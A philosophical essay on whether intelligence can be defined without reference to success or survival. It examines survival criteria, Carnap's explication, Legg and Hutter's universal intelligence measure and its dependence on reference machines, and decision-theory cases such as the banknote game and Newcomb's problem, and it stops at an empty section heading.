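# Can intelligence be defined without reference to success or survival?

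## The question and the kinds of definition in dispute

In everyday use, intelligence means the ability to reason, learn, understand and get around difficulties. Researchers also apply the word to animals and machines, but they have not agreed on a standard definition. Most proposed definitions mention some kind of success, such as solving a problem or reaching a goal, and a few mention survival.

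These ideas conflict when applied to humans and bacteria. Humans solve problems that no other species can, from writing to quantum computing, but the weapons they have built may drive them extinct. Bacteria solve none of these problems and have lasted for billions of years. The dispute is over whether problem solving or survival bears on intelligence.

The physicist Stephen Hawking (1996), in *Life in the Universe*, counted the human race as intelligent life even though much of its behaviour had been "pretty stupid, and not calculated to aid the survival of the species". The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, discussed how to test the intelligence of animals. A tester can check a child's score against later school results, but it is much less clear what to check an animal's score against. They remarked that if the standard were survival or number of offspring,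 bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They clearly meant this as a reason to look for another standard, but someone who takes survival seriously as a standard could accept the conclusion instead.

### Three families of definition

The disagreement is at least a century old. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected the opinions of twenty-four experts in a 1986 book on the same subject. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and arranges them by author. If they are sorted instead by what intelligence depends on, most fall into one of three families, with some overlap.

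On a process definition, intelligence depends on how a result comes about and not only on the result. The psychologist Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, for example, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking." A detective who reasons well from planted evidence and accuses the wrong man has still shown this ability.

Under a success definition, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals or solve problems, whatever the goals are. A typical example is W. V. Bingham's definition, "the ability of an organism to solve new problems".

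The survival criterion is the view that the long-run survival of an individual, a lineage or a species shows or constitutes intelligence. The psychologist Anne Anastasi came close to it when she described intelligence as the "combination of abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". The cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick came closer with "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Only these two of the 71 definitions mention staying alive, and neither mentions a species. The claim that a species which destroys itself was never intelligent therefore goes well beyond both.

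Warwick (2012) later defined intelligence, in *Artificial intelligence the basics*, as the variety of information-processing that enables a being to "autonomously pursue its survival". This definition specifies survival as the goal but no longer requires success, since a being can pursue survival and fail. That moves it some way back towards the process family.

"Adapt" causes the most trouble in sorting the 71 definitions, more than a dozen of which use it or a related word. It can mean changing one's behaviour in response to experience, becoming well suited to one's surroundings, or, in biology, having traits that help an organism survive and reproduce. A reader can confuse these senses without noticing, and so mistake a process definition for a survival criterion.

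In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) gives a definition that explicitly does not require success. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while short of knowledge and resources, where adaptation is "the attempt, not the consequence". A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Wang also limits adaptation to changes within one system's lifetime, which excludes the evolution of species. One of his reasons for looking at process is that a program can solve many problems perfectly by trying every possibility in turn, yet people do not usually consider that method intelligent. In a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis, 56 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions offered.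 A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of Wang's definition but argues that success at tasks should have a slightly larger role, because this is closer to how people use the word "intelligence" of animals and human experts.

Legg and Hutter make a sharper objection to process definitions. They argue that Terman's merely shifts the problem from defining intelligence to defining abstract thinking, and that definitions that appeal to imagination or consciousness have the same flaw. They prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and to leave open which capacities produce it, since a machine might have some that humans lack. This helps in comparing very different beings, but it also means that anything that produces the effect counts as intelligent, however it does so.

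### Whose goals, which environments, how long

Success requires a goal, and definitions of intelligence based on success differ on who chooses it. In a 2003 interview that Legg and Hutter quote, Sternberg says the individual does. He defines intelligence as skill in "achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. Philosophers would call this instrumental success, which means achieving one's aim, whether or not the aim is good. Howard Gardner, the psychologist known for the theory of multiple intelligences, makes the goal depend on culture. The problems solved or the products made must be ones "valued within one or more cultural settings". An expert safe-breaker would therefore meet Sternberg's definition, but would meet Gardner's only if some culture valued opening safes.

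Under a survival criterion, the person who writes the definition chooses the goal for everybody, including those who would knowingly give up some years of life for something they care about more. Sternberg himself has moved towards such a criterion. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he asks whether supposedly intelligent behaviour has helped to perpetuate the human and other species.

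Definitions also differ in the environment they consider, meaning everything an agent acts on and receives information from. Anastasi confines it to one culture. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in "a wide range of environments". Warwick would judge each being in the surroundings it lives in, and he thinks it wrong to call a creature stupid because it cannot make a cup of tea. This is fair to each creature, but it makes comparison difficult. If a spider does well in its web and a human does well in an office, the definition gives us no way to decide which is more intelligent. Widening the range gives a common scale, but somebody then has to decide which environments to include and how much each one counts.

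The most important choice for the survival criterion is the time horizon, the span over which one counts success. Legg and Hutter raise it by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. If the child must perform at once, the adult does better, but largely because of experience. If there is no time limit, success may take very little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They settle on treating intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

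Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds a related difficulty in the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have some marshmallows now or more later. If we define intelligence as getting the most reward and count the reward at each moment, the child who grabs the marshmallows rates as more intelligent, although most people think it more intelligent to wait. If we count only at the end, the child who waited rates higher, but we cannot tell whether that child foresaw the larger reward or just happened to make the better choice. Measuring over a longer period thus corrects one error but makes the outcome weaker evidence of what the child was thinking. We can at least ask the child why they waited. A lineage's record of survival over a hundred million years, through asteroids and ice ages, must be far weaker evidence of foresight.

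### Fact, meaning and begging the question

Arguments about intelligence and success often conflate two questions. The first is whether intelligence usually leads to success, a factual question that we would answer with observations such as school records or fossils. The second is whether success is part of what the word "intelligence" means, a conceptual question that observations alone can't settle. The factual question also depends on the conceptual one, because we can only find out whether intelligence leads to success if we can recognise it without first looking at who succeeded.

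The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam make a claim of each sort in *What is intelligent life?* One is the factual claim that intelligence is not central to the success of most life. They argue that grasses have spread through very different environments without planning, and that every species alive today is the equal of humans in "the success game" simply because it still exists. The factual claim makes sense only if success is no proof of intelligence. Someone who defined intelligence by survival would have to say that grasses are highly intelligent.

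Desmond and Haslam's conceptual claim is that "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped human ancestors to thrive. Their example is the California ground squirrel. People are impressed when it rubs itself with chewed rattlesnake skin to disguise its scent, but not when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing normally protects it from predators that notice movement. On this account, success helps explain why humans have the concept. It does not follow that every intelligent act must succeed, just as the usefulness of eyes to our ancestors does not mean that everything we see must be useful.

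Mixing up the two questions makes it easy to beg the question, which in logic means assuming the point in dispute, either in the premises or in a definition. Suppose two friends disagree about whether rich people are happier than poor people. One of them defines happiness as having plenty of money and concludes that the rich are happier. The claim is true under that definition, but the friend has learned nothing about how anyone feels.

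The argument "Humans will turn out not to have been intelligent if they wipe themselves out, because intelligence is whatever keeps a species going" also assumes what it sets out to show, since the other side rejects that definition of intelligence. We make the same mistake if we define intelligence as abstract thinking and then conclude that survival has nothing to do with it.

Warwick gives an ugly example of people using a measure to reach the conclusion they wanted. In Germany in 1911, a professor had to have a head circumference of at least 52 centimetres, a rule that served to keep women out. Bayerthal, a leading medical physicist of the time, said there was no need to ask about the heads of women of genius because no such women existed.

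### What a definition is for

A definition begs the question only when someone uses it as evidence. It would therefore help to choose between definitions on grounds that do not already assume the answer about humans and bacteria. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a set of such grounds around 1950, mainly with the concept of probability in mind.

Carnap called the activity explication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on his work explains, it means replacing a somewhat unclear concept with a clearer and more exact one for some purpose. No explication is simply the correct one, and one concept may have several for different purposes. What we can ask is whether a proposed replacement does its job better than the alternatives, and Carnap gave four tests for that, each a matter of degree. Chen applies them to intelligence:

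- **Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should fit most of the cases in which people already use the word. If we defined intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, we could measure it beautifully, and it would not be intelligence.
- **Exactness.** The wording should have one clear meaning. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for defining intelligence through "understand" and "learn well", which are about as vague as the word they explain.
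- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help people to state general laws. Since nobody can know this in advance, Chen looks for two signs of it: whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost, and whether those who do better in the test also do better in similar situations outside it.
- **Simplicity.** The definition should be as simple as the other three tests permit. Carnap gave this one the least weight.

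A definition can meet some of the tests for a good definition and fail others. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, which is fairly exact and has been very fruitful in research on humans, but excludes dogs, infants and anyone who cannot read the test. Problem-solving definitions are simple, but they usually have to specify that the problems be "complex", which Chen finds inexact. They also make physical advantages count as intelligence. A person sitting inside a very strong and precise robot can solve more problems than the same person outside it, but is presumably no more intelligent.

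Definitions by adaptation to the environment do worst on similarity. They count bacteria as intelligent, along with tardigrades, tiny animals that withstand freezing and high pressure. Chen, whose own definition combines prediction with the ability to benefit from it, concludes that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than its definition.

A defender of the survival criterion can reply that ordinary use is human use, and Warwick offers his definition because he thinks the usual ones are far too biased towards humans. Carnap, too, allowed large departures from ordinary use. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped doing so because the narrower concept served their research better. Wang, who applied the four tests to intelligence before Chen did, admits that researchers weigh them differently and that the weights are subjective. Someone who gives little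 weight to similarity to ordinary use can therefore accept a definition that counts bacteria as intelligent.

This freedom has a limit, which the philosopher Peter Strawson pointed out in an objection to Carnap's whole method. He wrote that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", not to solve the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing the original question may be no loss. I think both remarks are too general to settle the case of intelligence, but the whale example suggests a way to settle it. Biologists gained something from their new concept of fish. If "intelligence" is redefined to mean lasting a long time, the new meaning should likewise give us some law or prediction that the word "persistence" did not.

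## Legg and Hutter's measure: intelligence as expected success

Most definitions of intelligence do badly on Carnap's test of exactness. Among those that define intelligence as success, Legg and Hutter's does best. They began with a verbal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a rat or a program. Legg and Hutter turned this definition into an equation that gives every agent a score. To do so, they had to specify whose goals count, in which environments and over how long, which a verbal definition can leave vague.

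Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention reasoning or planning, though they take intelligence to be the effect of such capacities. An agent that could not plan would do worse in some environments, so a measure of success over many environments reflects planning without listing it. Efficiency does not affect the score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

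Legg and Hutter require an agent to have goals, though they allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense. They argue that nobody could observe its intelligence, which would also have no practical consequences. This claim about evidence is a reason to measure intelligence by success, but it does not show that intelligence is success. Someone who works out chess positions in her head, and never plays a game or tells anyone, may be very good at chess even though a tester would have no evidence of it. The argument is also weaker for machines than for people, since we can sometimes read a program to see how it gets its results. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent works internally, even if it looks up its answers in a gigantic table.

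### From a sentence to a formula

In the formal version, an agent (π) and an environment (μ) take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Mathematically, π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far, and μ does the same for each observation and reward.

In Legg and Hutter's first example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin came up heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would be the best guess, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch to it.

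Legg and Hutter put the goal into their equation as a reward. Building a goal into each agent would have limited the agent to that goal, and they could not assume that the agent would understand an explanation, since even a dog or a cat does not. So they reward the behaviour they want, as an animal trainer does. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward can depend on anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

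V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all chance outcomes. In one round of guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, V is 0.5 for guessing one and 0.25 for guessing none, even if both coins land tails. Because the measure uses expected success, a choice can count as intelligent even when it turns out to be fatal.

Legg and Hutter then combine the results from different environments. They include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because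 a short program can print it, while a long random string generally has a high K because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, at least on average, for reasoning this way.

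An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum over all these environments of the weight times the expected reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Suppose there were only two environments, a game of pressing two buttons alternately (K = 3) and a maze (K = 6). Real programs would be much longer. The button game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze 1/64. Agent A, which is good at the button game, scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/64, or about 0.114.

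| | Reward in button game | Reward in maze | Score if the button game is simpler | Score if the maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.066 | 0.131 |

Agent B earns more total reward, 1.4 against 1.0, but ranks second because it does best in the environment with less weight. If we swap the two environments' complexities, B ranks first by a wide margin, though neither agent has changed.

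The weights have large effects in the full measure too. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and not among the simplest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would beat it. This fits the idea that intelligence should be general, but the preference for simplicity goes much further. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest, which are tiny programs. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human, whose brain is specialised for human senses, would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

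### How far ahead to look

The formula adds up rewards over time, so it needs a rule for comparing early rewards with late ones. Which of two agents is more successful can depend on when we stop counting. Legg and Hutter imagine a quick agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, and an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 turns while it tries things out, then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640, and by turn 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

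Measuring success over an unlimited time does not always show which of two agents is better. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), their first paper on the measure, compares an agent that always acts at random with one that acts badly for 100 turns, perfectly until turn 5,000, and at random from then on. The random agent is more successful in the short term and the other agent in the medium term, but they are equally successful in the long run.

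Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually account for time by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. If the factor is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at ten turns away and 0.004 at a hundred. With this factor, the quick agent scores 0.90 and the explorer 0.21, where 1 is the highest possible score. With a factor of 0.999, the explorer scores higher, at 0.94 to the quick agent's 0.90.

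Legg and Hutter reject a fixed discount factor for two reasons. First, it limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, an agent will not plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and for any such limit there is a task that needs more. Looking five turns ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Second, each factor would give a different definition of intelligence, and they want only one. They considered dividing the reward at each turn by the square of the turn's number, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, as a person of 30 might plan for the next 30 years. They settled on a simpler solution and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite without discounting.

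This solution moves the choice of time horizon into the environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one sliding down, but all rewards halve with every turn. An agent that explored for 80 turns would miss almost all the reward. In an environment that gave no reward until turn 1,000, the same agent would lose nothing by exploring for those 80 turns.

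How much patience raises an agent's overall score therefore depends on the weight K gives to environments that reward patience. A program that delays a reward must specify the length of the delay. Most very large numbers take more bits to specify than small ones, although a round number such as a billion takes few. Setting the value of patience by the lengths of these programs may be convenient, but it is hardly an argument about how far ahead an intelligent agent ought to look.

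*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical test that drops the limit on total reward, because Legg and Veness had no way of knowing whether a randomly chosen program would respect it. They instead ran trials of a fixed length and counted every turn equally, which still meant choosing a horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, says that somebody has to choose a way of discounting in tasks without a fixed end, because the trade-off between short-term and long-term reward has no unique best solution.

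### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, which would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. A machine resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Changing the reference machine could therefore swap the complexities of the button game and the maze.

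Legg and Hutter knew about the problem in 2007. They had a partial answer in the theorem that changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. They expected the effect on the ranking to be minor for simple machines and highly intelligent agents. But a fixed number of bits can reverse a ranking, as three bits did in the example above.

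Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get by examining AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

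To make AIXI fail, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. They then choose the weights so that this environment counts for, say, 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent that makes the right first move scores more than 0.999 and one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, whatever else they can do. Since we can choose which action leads to hell, we can pick the one AIXI would take.

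The same method can give almost any agent a high score. We choose a behaviour and give most of the weight to an environment that is normal as long as the agent follows that behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter prove that any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

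An AIXI that started with such weights would also behave stupidly. Leike and Hutter call such weights dogmatic, because the threat of hell keeps the agent to a fixed doctrine. If following the doctrine meant predicting only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI would keep getting a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half. It would never learn that the threat was empty, because it would have to depart from the doctrine to find out.

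These machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller started from how easily machines can simulate one another and looked for a stable set of probabilities over all of them, but no such set exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody then has to choose the standard machine. This requirement may not exclude much either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI obedient for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the doctrine, but this adds very little length if the doctrine is "do nothing".

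Nobody has found a natural machine since. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which deals with the related problem of predicting sequences, gives what it calls a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for prediction, it cannot be a class that allows arbitrary weights. Leike and Hutter mention a different remedy, making the agent explore more so that its average reward eventually approaches the best available, whatever machine it began with. Such an agent has to try things it knows are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard by walking into an inescapable trap, since even a poor reward is the best available once it is inside.

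The choice of machine may matter less in practice than the theorems suggest. Legg and Veness expected that, with ordinary learning programs and a fairly natural machine, the choice would affect the results without making the test useless. They used a programming language with eight symbols, which made it easy to generate environments at random. But they used only that language, so we can't tell from their results how much the ranking would change with another. They also suggested using a more complex machine that resembled the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often in the test as it does in life. That would make the score more useful, but the weights would no longer come from mathematics alone.

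### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even if someone found a natural machine, we could still ask why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and say that, however it is defined, they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature contains both elementary particles and galaxies. They also cite Tom Sterkenburg's recent defence of the razor in machine learning, which argues that a preference for simplicity helps a learner and expressly avoids assuming that the truth is simple.

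The complaint about vagueness fails, because K is exact once we have chosen a machine. The complaint about likelihood is stronger, since Legg and Hutter describe the weights as probabilities. They could instead defend the weights without claiming that they describe the world. Any weights over an infinite list of environments must shrink towards zero if their total is to stay finite, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that use Occam's razor, as intelligence tests do. But the score would then measure how well an agent does in environments that the testers chose to emphasise, which need not be the ones it is likely to meet.

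Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin without weights. In decision theory, we first list the situations that might be real and discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several options usually remain, with no uniquely best way to choose among them. This first step would discard none of Legg and Hutter's agents. Leike and Hutter prove that for every agent there is a "buddy" environment that rewards it and punishes its rival at the first point where the two act differently. If the list includes all computable environments, every agent therefore does better than any given rival in at least one of them. We can rank the agents only if we shorten the list or give some environments more weight than others.

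A more radical repair drops simplicity altogether. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) blames the problem on treating a mind as software separate from the machine running it and the world around it. He describes a task as a set of inputs with a set of correct outputs, weights all tasks equally, and judges learners by how few examples they need before they can handle a wider task. He argues that the best strategy is to choose the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. Simple rules often work well anyway, and a follow-up, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), suggests this is because they can also tend to be weak when the vocabulary for describing things is finite.

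This removes Occam's razor, but equal weights still depend on how we count the tasks. Bennett's tasks exist only relative to a chosen vocabulary, so a different vocabulary gives a different list. He also says the choice of which outputs count as correct is arbitrary. Staying alive can be a task in his scheme, with all the behaviour that keeps an organism alive as the correct outputs, but so can anything else the vocabulary can express.

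### Which outcomes count

Legg and Hutter's measure is just as neutral about goals. They point out that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that reward is an interpretation of what happens, as pain is when we touch something hot. An agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, so strictly, a separate goal system should observe the world and reward the agent. For convenience, they make this system part of the environment. The sum then includes every rule for assigning rewards that a computer could follow, within the limit on total reward, and gives some rules more weight than others only because they are shorter to write down.

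Legg and Veness made the neutrality explicit. In their test, the first bit of each program determines whether the program swaps good and bad rewards, so every environment has a counterpart with the opposite goal and the same weight. If one program rewards an agent for keeping a simulated animal alive, its counterpart rewards the agent for letting the animal die. A good agent works out which environment it is in and acts accordingly.

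Survival adds nothing to the agent's score by itself either, though it will often help the agent earn reward. In Leike and Hutter's version, an environment may stop sending signals. They mention that this could be read as the agent's death, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that reading. An agent that dies loses the reward it would still have earned, which is nothing if it has already collected everything.

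One can object to adding up results from such different environments at all. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) observe that a single sum assumes we can compare all environments on one scale. Pluralists, who think there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure, reject this assumption. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask how much weight the desert should get. But Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if we judge each species only in its own surroundings, nearly every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Refusing to choose weights therefore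 has much the same result as defining intelligence by survival.

The alternative is to choose the weights openly. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, and that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". Under a strict restriction, many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal would no longer hold. People would also again be choosing the goals, as they do under Gardner's definition.

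A defender of the survival criterion could likewise give all the weight to environments that reward a lineage for lasting. The result would be a precise version of the criterion, except that it would measure how long the lineage could be expected to last rather than how long it did last. The formula would work equally well with all the weight on proving theorems or writing songs, so the defender would need a separate reason for choosing survival.

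## The banknote game: when the intelligent choice is fatal

Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference between expected and actual success with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note. If the player says no, the questioner pockets it. He then asks the same question about the next note. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but by the 13th note will have settled on yes. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note.

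A very dim player who has not noticed any connection between the answers and the money might happen to say no at that point and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". They say yes was the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew, although it was not the most successful one.

A player who noticed the outline of a gun under the questioner's jacket might also say no and live. The dim player does the same, so we cannot tell from one game which of them is intelligent. We could find out by watching a hundred games with different clues, because only the intelligent player would keep noticing them.

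### Why yes is the better answer beforehand

Suppose the player thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that saying yes to the next note will be fatal, and values her life at $10 million. Her expected loss from saying yes is $10 million divided by a billion, or one cent. Her gain is $10, so saying yes is better than saying no by $9.99. If a billion people faced these odds and all said yes, they would collect about $10 billion, and on average one would die.

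The size of the loss matters as well as its probability, so Legg and Hutter are not quite right that an intelligent agent takes the actions we would expect to be "the most likely ones to lead to success". If the chance of a trap were one in a thousand, saying yes would still win the note 999 times out of 1,000, but the expected loss would be $10,000. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this mistake because it uses average reward.

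The $10 million is the value the player puts on her own life. Someone who valued her life at more than $10 billion should say no even if the chance of dying were one in a billion, but by the same reasoning she should almost never cross a road. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards a player loses by dying, so if there were nothing to gain after the twentieth note, she would lose at most the last eight notes, or $80.

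### Whose expectations count

Expected success depends heavily on whose probabilities we use. If we use the true ones, the dim player wins the argument. The questioner decided before the game to shoot anyone who said yes to the 13th note, so the true probability that yes is fatal is 1, and the expected loss is the full $10 million. Whenever the facts already settle the outcome, expected success calculated from the true probabilities is the same as actual success.

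If we instead judge answers by the player's own beliefs, we count too many of them as intelligent. A player might say no to the 13th note because he believes thirteen is unlucky. Given that belief, saying no has the higher expected value, and it saves his life. But nothing he has seen supports the belief, and few people would call his answer intelligent.

A better choice is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given the player's evidence. Legg and Hutter's formula comes close to this. In the game with the gunman, the player who says yes scores lower than the one who says no. But the formula also includes the plain game without a gunman, which is simpler and so usually has more weight. If the gunman adds 20 bits to the program, his game has about a millionth of the plain game's weight. The ideal reasoner here starts by expecting simple worlds, and the doubts about reference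 machines apply to this reasoner too.

This standard is also very demanding. An ideal reasoner who knew only the rules of chess could work out the best move in every position, so every human player falls short of the standard. To call any of them intelligent, we need a standard that people can meet to different degrees.

### Ignorance and stupidity

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed such a standard and developed it in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) had already used it in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* to assess Soar, their design for a generally intelligent program. They describe an ideal agent with a body, goals and knowledge. If it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it chooses that action. Its memory and its ability to apply what it knows are unlimited, so we can work out its behaviour from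 its knowledge and goals alone. A real system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates this ideal.

Newell's collaborator John Laird put the idea more bluntly in a letter in *The Preliminary Discussions*, a 2000 exchange among advisers to a workshop on measuring the performance of intelligent systems. He wrote that a system that lacks knowledge is "just ignorant", while one that has it and doesn't use it is "stupid". Under this distinction, the player who dies in round 13 is only ignorant, because what the player lacked was knowledge.

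The dim player also seems ignorant, since he doesn't know that saying yes wins money, but he should have worked it out after watching the questioner hand over or pocket twelve notes. Laird allows for this by suggesting that available knowledge can include whatever we should expect a system to learn from its experience. This partly reintroduces the ideal reasoner, because somebody has to decide what the system should have learned.

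Newell's standard also requires us to find out what a system knows. Otherwise we could excuse any mistake by saying the system must have lacked some piece of knowledge. It is easier to find out what Soar knows than what a rat or a person knows, because Soar stores its long-term knowledge as rules that its designers can read.

Rosenbloom and colleagues separate intelligence from a system's generality, the range of goals it can have and knowledge it can acquire and use. A thermostat that knew only the temperature, and always acted correctly on it, would seem perfectly intelligent within its tiny scope. Legg and Hutter make generality part of intelligence, so they would give the thermostat a very low score. Their measure fits the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" better here, but Newell's makes it clearer why the player in round 13 did nothing stupid.

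Laird thought Newell's definition fitted fairly well with defining intelligence as success, provided the emphasis was on choosing actions the system thinks will achieve its goals. Another adviser wanted to drop success and define intelligence as the ability to draw inferences and form new rules. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman objected that this would not distinguish intelligence from what any good adaptive control system does.

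### Newcomb's problem

In the banknote game, players who say yes do better on average, even though one of them is very unlucky. Newcomb's problem is harder, because many philosophers think the rational choice does worse even on average. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

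| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both receive an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000. *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* calculates that taking one box pays more on average if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance.

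The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. In either column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it would bring about, therefore take both. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how likely good outcomes are given that someone takes it, so they take one. Horwich points out in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that the two theories recommend the same actions in normal circumstances, so our intuitions about familiar decisions can't show which theory is right. He rejects the causal theory for other reasons, including that it is more complicated.

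One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If a hundred of each played, we would expect about 99 millionaires among the one-boxers and one among the two-boxers. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. If a billionaire gave a million dollars to everyone who believed that the Earth was flat, the believers would be richer than the rest of us, but their belief would still be false.

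### Testing choices or testing methods

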